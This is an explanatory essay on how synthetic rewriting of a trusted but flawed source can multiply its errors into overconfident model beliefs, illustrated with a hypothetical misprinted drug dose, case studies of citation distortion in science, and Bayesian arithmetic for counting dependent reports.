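# How synthetic data expansion can multiply an authoritative source's errors into confident beliefs

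## What synthetic expansion is, and the question it raises

In synthetic expansion, a language model turns a fixed set of source texts into many more training documents with the same content. Developers use it when they have a small body of text they trust, such as an encyclopedia, a technical standard or a textbook, and want a new model to learn it thoroughly. The original text is the seed source, the model that writes the new documents is the rewriter, and each new document is a descendant of the seed.

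Suppose the seed is a respected dosing manual with one wrong entry. The correct daily dose of a drug is 5.0 mg, but a typesetting error removed the decimal point, so the manual lists 50 mg. A developer building a medical assistant uses a rewriter to turn the page into 100 documents, including quiz questions, a lecture handout, a summary for nurses, and a conversation between a pharmacist and a trainee. The rewriting is faithful, so the assistant trains on 100 differently worded documents that all give the dose as 50 mg, although the only evidence for that dose is still one line in one book.

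The same problem has occurred in science, where chains of citations made one mistaken claim look like a consensus. For language models, the questions are whether the assistant becomes more confident in the 50 mg figure than one line in one manual justifies, and whether records of each document's origin could prevent that.

### How a model takes in a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that this token gets a little more probability the next time. The quantity that training reduces is the loss, which for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T is

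−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

If the training text reads "the daily dose is 50 mg", the loss falls when the model moves probability towards 50 and away from 5, whether or not the sentence is true.

Developers usually train models in stages. They start with pretraining on a very large, general collection of text, which for Meta's Llama 3 was about 15 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining applies the same next-token objective to a narrower collection, such as medical or legal text. Finetuning is a shorter round that adapts the model to a particular use. The most common form is instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They can add expanded documents at any of these stages.

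Expansion is useful because this way of learning is inefficient. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied restatements to learn a given fact. For linear algebra, the internet already supplies them in lecture notes, forum answers and code. A new branch of mathematics that exists only in a few authoritative textbooks is much harder to teach, and so is a manual that gives each dose once. Expansion generates the missing variety. Yang and colleagues turned 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million, or 350 tokens for each original one. The SYNTH dataset, described in *It's All Training* (2026), starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and amplifies every seed segment 100 times, the same multiple as in the dosing example.

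Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, connect the turn to synthetic data with worries that the supply of human-written text will not keep up with demand. Developers also have a reason to choose high-quality seed text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), a training mix with rephrased high-quality web pages scored 49.2% on average, against 48.6% for one with rephrased low-quality pages. The gap is small, but it favors reputable sources, which developers are least likely to check line by line. *It's All Training* calls the content of its Wikipedia passages "verified facts", although the only verification is that the passages come from Wikipedia.

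### Three practices that resemble it

A program that looks for matching strings can find and delete exact copies in a training set, but 100 rewrites of the dosing page may have no long string in common apart from the drug's name and the dose. The varied wording that hides their common source also seems to help models learn better. *It's All Training* cites earlier work by Maini and colleagues in which rewritten web text supported memorization better than literal repetition did.

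*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines distillation as training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. A small model trained on a large model's answers about drugs picks up whatever the large model would have answered. In synthetic expansion, the manual is supposed to supply the content and the rewriter only the wording. Distillation and synthetic expansion overlap in practice, because a rewriter can add things it learned elsewhere, and the SYNTH developers first trained their rewriters on examples from a frontier model.

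Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare content, disappear first. Sampling alone can cause this. If a statement makes up a share q of the text and the next model trains on M samples, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − q)^M. For a statement expected to appear once (q = 1/M), this is about 37%, and later generations that see only generated text cannot recover the statement once it is gone. In the paper's small language-model experiment, the researchers repeatedly finetuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on text from the previous generation. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each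 generation, performance degraded only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues extended that last result by pretraining sequences of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error on test text rose from generation to generation when each generation's synthetic text replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic text accumulated alongside the original data. They also proved that, for a simple linear model trained on accumulated data, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

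*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, finds that in a regression setting, as little as one synthetic item per 1,000 can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving performance. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean improvement that stalls.

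Neither result applies well to the dosing manual. There the rewriter works from a fixed source, perhaps only once, and expansion makes a statement that occurs once common, whereas collapse erases rare statements. Keeping the original data, the usual protection against collapse, doesn't help here either, because the original page contains the wrong dose.

### Inherited and introduced errors

The 50 mg dose is an inherited error, a mistake already in the seed source that a faithful rewriter copies. If the rewriter changed "once daily" to "twice daily" in one of the handouts, that would be an introduced error, a mistake that isn't in the seed source.

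*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) notes that models are likely to absorb factual errors from internet text unless someone carefully cleans the data, and that generating synthetic text can add more. In samples of 10,000 documents from each source, synthetic text contained more factual errors than real text, though the difference narrowed as the seed data grew.

Developers have concentrated on introduced errors, which they can do something about. Yang and colleagues keep the source document in front of the rewriter while it writes, to make fabrication less likely. An evaluator can also compare the output with the source. *It's All Training* tests the finished model's factual precision this way, splitting its answers into single claims and labeling each one as supported or contradicted by the original Wikipedia article. This kind of check would catch "twice daily" but would mark 50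 mg as supported.

Errors introduced during expansion tend to be scattered, so one handout contradicts the other 99 and the correct version still dominates. An error inherited from the source is the same in every handout, and it can look correct because agreement among documents is normally a sign that a claim is sound.

### Calibration, and three ways to read confidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so they were overconfident by nine points. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and the models were often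 underconfident on easy ones.

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter, and the results depend heavily on the task. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found the same model almost perfectly calibrated when it judged whether portraits were AI-generated, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open mathematical problems that it had picked itself. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. Because those estimates were forecasts of success, they are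 a poor guide to how sure a model will be of a dose it has read.

Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. Suppose that manuals of this kind get one dose in 50 wrong. A reader with no other source should then be 98% confident in each dose, including the wrong one. Rereading the page, or reading 100 paraphrases of it, can make the reader certain of what the manual contains, but it gives no reason to be more than 98% confident that the dose is correct. The same standard applies to the assistant. Some rise in its confidence during training is legitimate, because a model that has seen the page once may not have learned it. The assistant becomes overconfident when its confidence exceeds the reliability of the source.

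Applying this standard requires a numerical measure of the model's confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the available measures into probability-based, verbalized and consistency-based ones.

The probability-based measure is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to an answer, such as the tokens "50 mg" after a question about the dose. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that an answer's length does not lower its score. The score is sensitive to the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

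Verbalized confidence is the number a model gives when a user asks how likely its answer is to be correct. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the practical choice for commercial systems. However, the number may partly reflect how the request is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models they tested gave nearly the same confidence to correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

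To measure confidence by consistency, a researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and counts each group. If 18 of 20 answers amount to 50 mg and two to 5 mg, the model's confidence in 50 mg is 90%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found this measure well calibrated in base models, which have only been pretrained, when they answered directly. The paper's explanation is that pretraining tends to find easy ways to lower the loss, and correcting miscalibration is one of them. For example, a model that gives its most likely answer 70% probability but is right 60% of the time could lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did letting the model reason at length before answering.

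This good behaviour is calibration to a body of text, so it helps only to the extent that the text is correct. If nearly every training document that mentions the drug gives 50 mg, the model minimises its loss by being nearly certain of 50 mg. Eighteen matching answers from one model are no more independent of each other than the 100 documents were.

### Four links from misprint to belief

For the missing decimal point to become a confident belief, four things have to happen, and any of them might fail.

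For the error to spread, the rewriter has to copy it. The correct dose may have been in the rewriter's own pretraining data, in which case the rewriter could correct the figure or leave it out of some documents.

The assistant then has to learn the figure from the copies. Other text in its training data may give 5 mg, and 100 documents are a small share of trillions of tokens. But if the drug is rarely mentioned, they could easily make up most of the training text about it.

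Learning has to raise the model's confidence as well as change its answer. An assistant that answers 50 mg and says it is 55% confident has absorbed the error but still gives its user a reason to look up the dose. The choice of measure matters because a rise in token probability does not by itself show that the model will sound surer.

Finally, the 100 documents may carry no sign that they share one root, the original source they all trace back to. A pharmacist who finds the same manual cited in the footnotes of 100 handouts can tell that the handouts amount to a single report. If the rewriter omits the manual's name and the developer attaches no provenance record (data recording a document's root and how the document was produced), the assistant cannot tell this from its training text.

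## How single errors spread through scientific citations

Scientific papers cite their sources, so a researcher can trace a claim back to the experiments behind it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein best known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or as established fact, and it was shaping research and treatment trials.

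### A claim resting on one laboratory

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for English-language articles that might mention muscle disease together with β amyloid or the molecules the body makes it from. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He sorted the 242 into papers with experimental data on the claim, reviews of myositis, papers on animal or cell models, and everything else. He recorded which papers each statement of the claim cited, and whether the citation was supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. The network had 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

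Greenberg identified the most authoritative papers using the kind of algorithm that search engines use to rank web pages. All of the top ten endorsed the claim, but only four contained data on whether it was true of patients. Those four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. They also had technical weaknesses. For instance, they didn't report how many muscle fibers were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor protein.

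Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers. Two more papers, from the laboratory behind the supportive papers, reported that β amyloid's precursor protein and the RNA that codes for it also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so neither is specific to inclusion body myositis.

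Greenberg defines citation bias as the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to the ten data papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. The laboratory that had written papers on both sides never cited one of its own critical papers, although it cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times. Authors who presented animals or cell cultures as models of the disease cited supportive data 31 times and critical data once.

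Greenberg also simulated a citation network without the bias, in which every supportive statement acknowledged the equivalent critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then reached authority status, so their ranking evidently depended on what authors chose to cite. He did no experiments on whether the claim is true.

He uses "amplification" to mean the growth of a claim's support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive citation paths, or chains of citations from paper to paper, grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Of all paths in the network, 63% ran through a single review article and 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. Four papers picked at random would have carried about 8%.

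Invention covers several ways of creating a fact by citation. One example is the claim that β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. Greenberg found this claim in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not address the timing. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Seven papers cited abstracts as if they were full papers, a total of 17 times, which made unreviewed findings look reviewed.

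The same habits appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine from the US National Institutes of Health under the Freedom of Information Act, and eight contained citation bias or invention.

### How 675 citations make 220,553 paths

The number of paths is so large because paths multiply where citations only add up. Suppose four authors write one paper each, in turn, and each cites all the earlier papers. They make six citations between them. Any selection of two or more of the four papers, put in order of date, forms a path, and there are 11 such selections. With n papers there are n(n − 1)/2 citations and

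2ⁿ − n − 1

paths. Eighteen papers written this way would contain 153 citations and 262,125 paths, more than Greenberg's whole network. Real authors cite much more sparsely, which is why his network needed 675 citations to reach a similar total.

A single citation can also gain paths long after publication. If a paths lead to the citing paper and b paths lead onward from the cited one, then (a + 1)(b + 1) paths run through the citation, and a grows whenever someone cites the citing paper or anything that leads to it. In an example from Greenberg, one of the critical papers had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two, but three papers wrongly cited it as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths, without anyone needing to misread the paper again.

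A path count therefore measures the number of citation routes through a literature, which depends little on the number of observations behind them. The ten data papers were all at least about 12 years old when Greenberg did his analysis, so the 777-fold growth came from papers citing other papers. A reader who took each supportive article as separate evidence would be double counting, or treating several reports with the same source as independent.

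### Lost qualifiers and unread sources

People who cite a paper can also turn a roughly sound statement into a false one. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the records of hospitalized patients. Among 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. Jick later told the Associated Press that the letter covered only short-term use in hospital and had no bearing on long-term use at home.

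*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter. They found that 439 articles (72%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Some authors made much stronger claims. A 1998 article, quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, described pain patients with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

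The missing qualifier is an introduced error, because the word "hospitalized" was in the letter. Introduced errors usually vary from one citer to the next, but four in five citers left out this same fact. Some probably picked up the wording from each other. Even people who summarize the same text independently will tend to cut the same parts, and qualifiers are easy to cut.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on care, and treat it as typical of how drug companies and others exerted influence. Their caution seems right insofar as citation counts don't measure what doctors prescribed. Greene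 and Chambers (2015) describe a similar case in *Pseudoaddiction*. They found 224 articles discussing the idea that patients who seek opioids may be undertreated for pain rather than addicted, and none of the articles had tested it empirically.

These counts don't show how many authors had read what they cited, but Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* estimates this from misprints in reference lists. There are perhaps 10,000 ways to get the digits in a reference wrong, so two authors will almost never make the same mistake by chance. If the same wrong page number appears in many papers, nearly all of their authors must have copied it from someone else's list. In the sample, 196 citations had misprints, but there were only 45 distinct misprints. If each distinct misprint came from one author who worked from the original, and every repeat came from a copier, then 45/196, or 23%,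 of the citing authors had read the paper. Some of the 45 may not have read it either, and the published estimate is about 20%.

An author can copy a reference and still read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury counter that before the internet, copying saved almost no effort for someone who had the original at hand, and that anyone who tried to find a paper through a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. Their argument is less convincing for authors who import references from a database.

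*An introduction to the theory of citing* also acknowledges a sampling problem. A copied citation can repeat an old misprint as well as introduce a new one, so copied citations are overrepresented among those with misprints, and the 20% estimate is too low for citations in general.

Other studies of copying found very different rates. *Theory of citing* (2011), a later paper from the same misprint research, describes a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. According to *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, 34 of them (23%) repeated the book's mistake. Hoerman and Nowicke examined only seven papers, each of which cited Cole and Cole and also quoted a passage from Ortega that Cole and Cole had misquoted. Six repeated the misquotation. Broadus's 23% counts only copying from the renowned book, so it would miss authors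 who took both references from a third paper that had the title right. Because a shared mistake is good evidence of a shared source, the method does establish that copying is common, but the true share of unread citations is uncertain.

### A correction that nobody had checked

The story of spinach and iron is often told as a warning against this sort of carelessness. Hamblin (1981) told it in *Fake!*, published in the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*. Researchers in the 1890s had supposedly misplaced a decimal point and overestimated the iron in spinach tenfold, and German chemists discovered the mistake in the 1930s. Hamblin gave no source for the story.

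Ole Bjørn Rekdal examined the story in a paper called "Academic Urban Legends", which The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) describes at length. Tracing the citations back turns up no 1930s study that corrects one from the 1890s, and no decimal error. The names of the German scientists change from version to version, and one paper moves the original research to the 1870s. Authors repeated the story to warn readers about an unchecked error without checking the story themselves.

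The criminologist Mike Sutton did much of the work of tracing the spinach story, beginning with *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010). His *The Spinach, Popeye, Iron, Decimal Error Myth is Finally Busted* traces it to the nutritionist Arnold Bender. Bender wrote that the fame of spinach "appears to have been based on a misplaced decimal point", as quoted in *The Dysology Hypothesis* (2010), while Hamblin's version omits the word "appears".

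Another reconstruction, *The wrong old narrative*, reports a real decimal error in a 1939 article in *Science*, but that article was about the iron in dried peas and beans. It suggests that Bender's memory combined this error with other oddities in the research on spinach, which is plausible but hard to prove. The story's practical advice was still sound, since spinach is not an especially good source of iron. Readers who checked only that conclusion would have had no reason to doubt the account of how the mistake arose.

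Even a well-sourced correction may not stop a claim from spreading. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing scientific myths. The citing authors affirmed the myth in 468 articles, were neutral in 105, and viewed it negatively in only 40. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* notes that authors also continue to cite retracted papers favorably.

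Sometimes the original source offers no evidence for its claim. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed and gave no evidence for the number. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total. Some authors had changed the number or its context, and some no longer named a source.

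### How often papers misstate what they cite

These cases were studied because something had gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often that happens. The best general figures come from studies that compare a sample of citations with their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations. "Quotation" here means any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it is word for word.

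They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. Major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all or the citing author seriously misrepresents it, make up 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors 7.8%. Another 5.3% are secondary quotations, which cite a review or other intermediary for someone else's finding. Many of the underlying studies count these as errors too. The studies differ a great deal, so the prediction interval for the error rate in a new study is wide, from 5% to 46%.

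Quotation accuracy shows no sign of improvement since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, put the total error rate at 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% in the newer analysis comes from a change in method. Many studies report only how many references they checked, although authors often cite a reference more than once. In the newer analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of quotations, which makes the denominator larger. When they applied the same method to the 28 studies in the 2015 meta-analysis, they got 17.0%.

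Fields outside medicine have similar problems. *Telephone Games*, a case study of a dubious performance measure in psychology, cites a sample of 3,347 claims, of which 9.5% completely mischaracterized the earlier findings. *MyCites* reports a study of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all.

The risk of error grows as a claim passes through a chain of citations. If each citation had an independent 8% chance of introducing a major error, a claim that passed through five would have a 34% chance of picking up at least one (1 − 0.92⁵). Errors in real citations are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

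These percentages also exclude errors copied accurately from the source, because comparing a quotation with its source can't reveal them. Baethge and Jergas point out that a quotation can be accurate even when the work it refers to is invalid.

A single chosen case can be misleading. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports that 70% of the citations of one paper on folic acid were inaccurate, compared with 12.3% for 19 other papers that the same laboratory published over the same period. Generalizing from the folic acid paper would overestimate the rate of inaccurate citations almost sixfold. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of citations to a single paper for this reason.

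The case studies show that a single weak source can come to look like a consensus, and they document the steps. They can't establish how often this happens, because none of the work described here follows a random sample of mistaken statements to see whether each one spreads, gets corrected or is ignored. That is the base rate that would matter most for synthetic expansion. Other letters in the *New England Journal of Medicine* received a median of 11 citations, which suggests that most short reports attract little attention, whether they are right or wrong.

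### When new experiments fail to correct a false claim

In a citation chain, the claim spreads without anyone testing it again. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a claim repeatedly and can still reach the wrong conclusion. The community begins with probability q₀ that the claim is true. Each test gives a positive result with probability α if the claim is false, and a negative result with probability β if it is true.

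Researchers publish all positive results but only a fraction ρ₀ of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, as if every result had been published. The process stops when belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, and the community accepts the claim as fact, or when belief falls below a lower threshold and the community rejects the claim.

The model is easiest to follow in log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the current belief. Every published positive result adds the same amount,

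ln((1 − β)/α),

and every published negative result adds ln(β/(1 − α)), which is below zero. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75.

On average, 1,000 tests of a false claim would give 50 positive and 950 negative results, and if researchers published everything, readers would soon reject the claim. If they publish only 5% of the negative results, readers see 50 positives and about 48 negatives. Because a positive result carries more weight than a negative one, readers become increasingly certain that the claim is true. At 10%, the 95 published negatives roughly cancel the 50 positives, and at higher rates readers begin to move towards rejecting the claim.

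The main result is that true claims almost always become accepted facts, but false ones often do too unless enough negative results are published. The number needed depends on the quality of the tests. With α = 0.05, β = 0.4 and strict thresholds, researchers have to publish negative results at least 20% as often as positive ones. Actual rates may be lower. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies as negative.

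Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't necessarily help. When the average publication moves belief in the wrong direction, a stricter threshold allows more publications to move it further. With α = 0.25, β = 0.2 and fewer than about 30% of negative results published, stricter thresholds made the model community more likely to accept a false claim. The community did much better when negative results became easier to publish as the claim gained acceptance. This may happen in practice because editors find surprising results more interesting.

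The model is deliberately simple. It follows one claim at a time, gives all tests the same known error rates, and assumes that research continues until there is a verdict. In practice, researchers lose interest in some claims, and Nissen and colleagues note that an accepted falsehood can eventually conflict with other facts and force a re-examination. The model therefore shows how false claims can become established, but it doesn't measure how many do.

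The model also describes a different mistake from the one in Greenberg's network. Every publication in the model reports a new experiment, and readers go wrong because they don't know which results are missing. When papers copy a claim, readers can overlook how few results there are. Both mistakes can occur in the same literature, as they did in the one on β amyloid.

### What carries over to machine rewriting

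Copying without checking is the citation problem that carries over most directly to synthetic data. A scientist who copies a reference could look up the original paper, but a model rewriting the dosing page usually has nothing to check it against except what it learned in pretraining.

Expansion can also drop qualifiers, because much of it consists of shortening and reformatting. If the manual gives a dose for adults with normal kidney function, a quiz question or one-line summary might omit the condition about kidney function. If 80 of the 100 documents omit it, the result will resemble the citations of Porter and Jick's letter. A check that compares single claims with the source may well miss this, because the dose matches the source and only the condition is missing. Checking for missing conditions as well as contradictions would help.

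Not knowing how many original sources support a claim could be a worse problem for a language model than for a scientist. Greenberg could trace 220,553 citation paths to a handful of data papers because authors had included references at every step, even if some were bad. If synthetic rewrites of a source include no references, even a later investigator can't trace their claims back to it.

Synthetic data expansion usually involves far fewer steps than a chain of citations. A hundred documents written directly from one page are each one step from the source, so there is less opportunity for "may" to become "does" through repeated retelling. The chains get longer only if developers expand documents that expansion produced.

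Greenberg argues that scientists have an incentive to join a prevailing view because it helps them publish and win grants, and that they then tend to interpret their own results in its favor. These motives don't apply to a model that rewrites source documents, because it has no career or earlier papers to protect.

Selective citing doesn't carry over in its usual form either, because a rewriter working from one source has no conflicting source to ignore. But the developer's choice of seed can produce the same imbalance without any bias against the truth. In Greenberg's network, supportive data received about 16 times as many citations as critical data. If a developer expands the faulty manual 100 times and a correct manual appears in the training data once, the faulty versions outnumber the correct one 100 to 1.

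## How much evidence repeated reports carry

A reader who counts documents will believe the 100 that give 50 mg over the one that gives 5 mg. This may be a mistake, depending on how the 100 came to give the same figure. In simple cases, we can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much evidence their agreement provides.

### One report and five copies

Suppose a reader thinks the dose must be either 5 mg or 50 mg and, before opening any book, considers the two equally likely. The reader also knows that manuals of this kind print the right dose 95% of the time. (That is less reliable than the 98% assumed earlier, but it makes the arithmetic tidier.)

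The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a report:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The manual prints 50 mg with probability 0.95 if that is the right dose and 0.05 if it isn't, so the ratio is 19. A reader who starts at even odds should end up at 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

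If five manuals had each established the dose independently, their log ratios would add up, so the odds would be 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to 1. For five rewrites of one page, however, the likelihood ratio for each new report has to account for the reports the reader has already seen. Once one rewrite gives the dose as 50 mg, another faithful rewrite is certain to give the same dose, whether or not it is right. The ratio for every rewrite after the first is therefore 1/1, its logarithm is zero, and the odds stay at 19 to 1 after five rewrites or 100. A reader who multiplied the odds by 19 every time would reach odds with 128 digits after 100 rewrites.

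That reader would also be very hard to correct. Suppose other manuals, independent and just as reliable, give the dose as 5 mg. For a reader who counted the copies as one report, the first such manual brings the odds back to even, and the second makes them 19 to 1 in favor of 5 mg. A reader who counted five copies as independent would need six manuals to reach those odds, and one who counted 100 copies would need 101.

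Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general rule in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* and use it to train language models. They count each root once, however many reports pass it on, so a report that only relays an existing root leaves the correct log odds unchanged.

In their model, the reader also has to estimate each source's reliability from its record, so a second genuine observation from the same source is worth less than the first. Suppose a source has been right 18 times and never wrong, and the reader had no prior view of its reliability. Its next observation has a likelihood ratio of 19, but a further observation that agrees has a ratio of only 10. Although the observations are separate, both are less trustworthy if the source is worse than its record suggests.

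### The same text can be worth different amounts

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a reader can't, in general, detect copying from the documents alone. Take a yes-or-no claim with even prior odds and two agreeing reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy of the other, the claim has a 70% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance is about 84.5%. The text is the same either way, so a rule that uses only the text gives the same answer in both cases and is off by at least seven percentage points in at least one of them.

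Similar wording can be a useful clue that reports share a source. But independent authors sometimes write nearly identical sentences, and a rewriter can produce very different ones from the same page.

Bara's term for a report that adds nothing is an epistemic Sybil extension, after Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities on a network. The definition is

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where Θ is the truth about the question, R is the set of reports already received, Z is the new report, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Wording plays no part in the definition.

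If a rewriter generates 100 documents from the manual and nothing else, the documents together hold no more information about the correct dose than the manual does. This follows from a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. The documents can make the manual's information easier to extract, which is why expansion helps a model learn, but they can't add to it.

### Reports that share some of their error

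Most real reports fall between perfect copies and independent observations. The effective number of sources is the number of independent reports that would carry as much evidence as a given set of dependent ones. It has a simple formula when the reports are numerical estimates with normally distributed errors.

Suppose that k people each estimate a quantity from the same document. Each estimate has an error with two parts. One part, with variance s, comes from the document and is the same for everyone. The other, with variance u, comes from each person's own reading and is independent of the others. Averaging the k estimates shrinks the individual part but leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average is

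s + u/k.

Let v = s + u be the variance of a single estimate and r = s/v the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average is then v[1 + (k − 1)r]/k. An average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k/[1 + (k − 1)r].

With 100 reports and r = 0.9, n is 100/90.1, or about 1.1. As k grows, n approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

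| Correlation r | 5 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between reports, which would be easy to overlook, makes 100 of them worth fewer than ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the Gaussian case for expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described such upper limits on the worth of dependent sources as "remarkably low".

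Experts tend to agree closely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these figures can't be used directly as r in the formula, because they are correlations between judgments rather than between errors. Two excellent forecasters with independent errors would still agree most of the time, because both are usually close to the truth.

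Bara tested the formula on reports written by a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. The memos never stated this revenue, so the model had to calculate it from three figures, such as one segment's sales as a percentage of another's. Each memo was somewhat wrong about the true revenue. Bara combined the estimates in two ways, one that treated all reports as independent and one that accounted for the shared memo, and checked how often each method's 95% interval contained the true revenue.

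With one report, the interval contained the truth 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the method that assumed independence produced intervals so narrow that they contained the truth only 26.3% of the time. For the method that allowed for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, the rate was 92.7% for both methods. The overconfidence therefore came from treating reports on one memo as independent, not from the number of reports.

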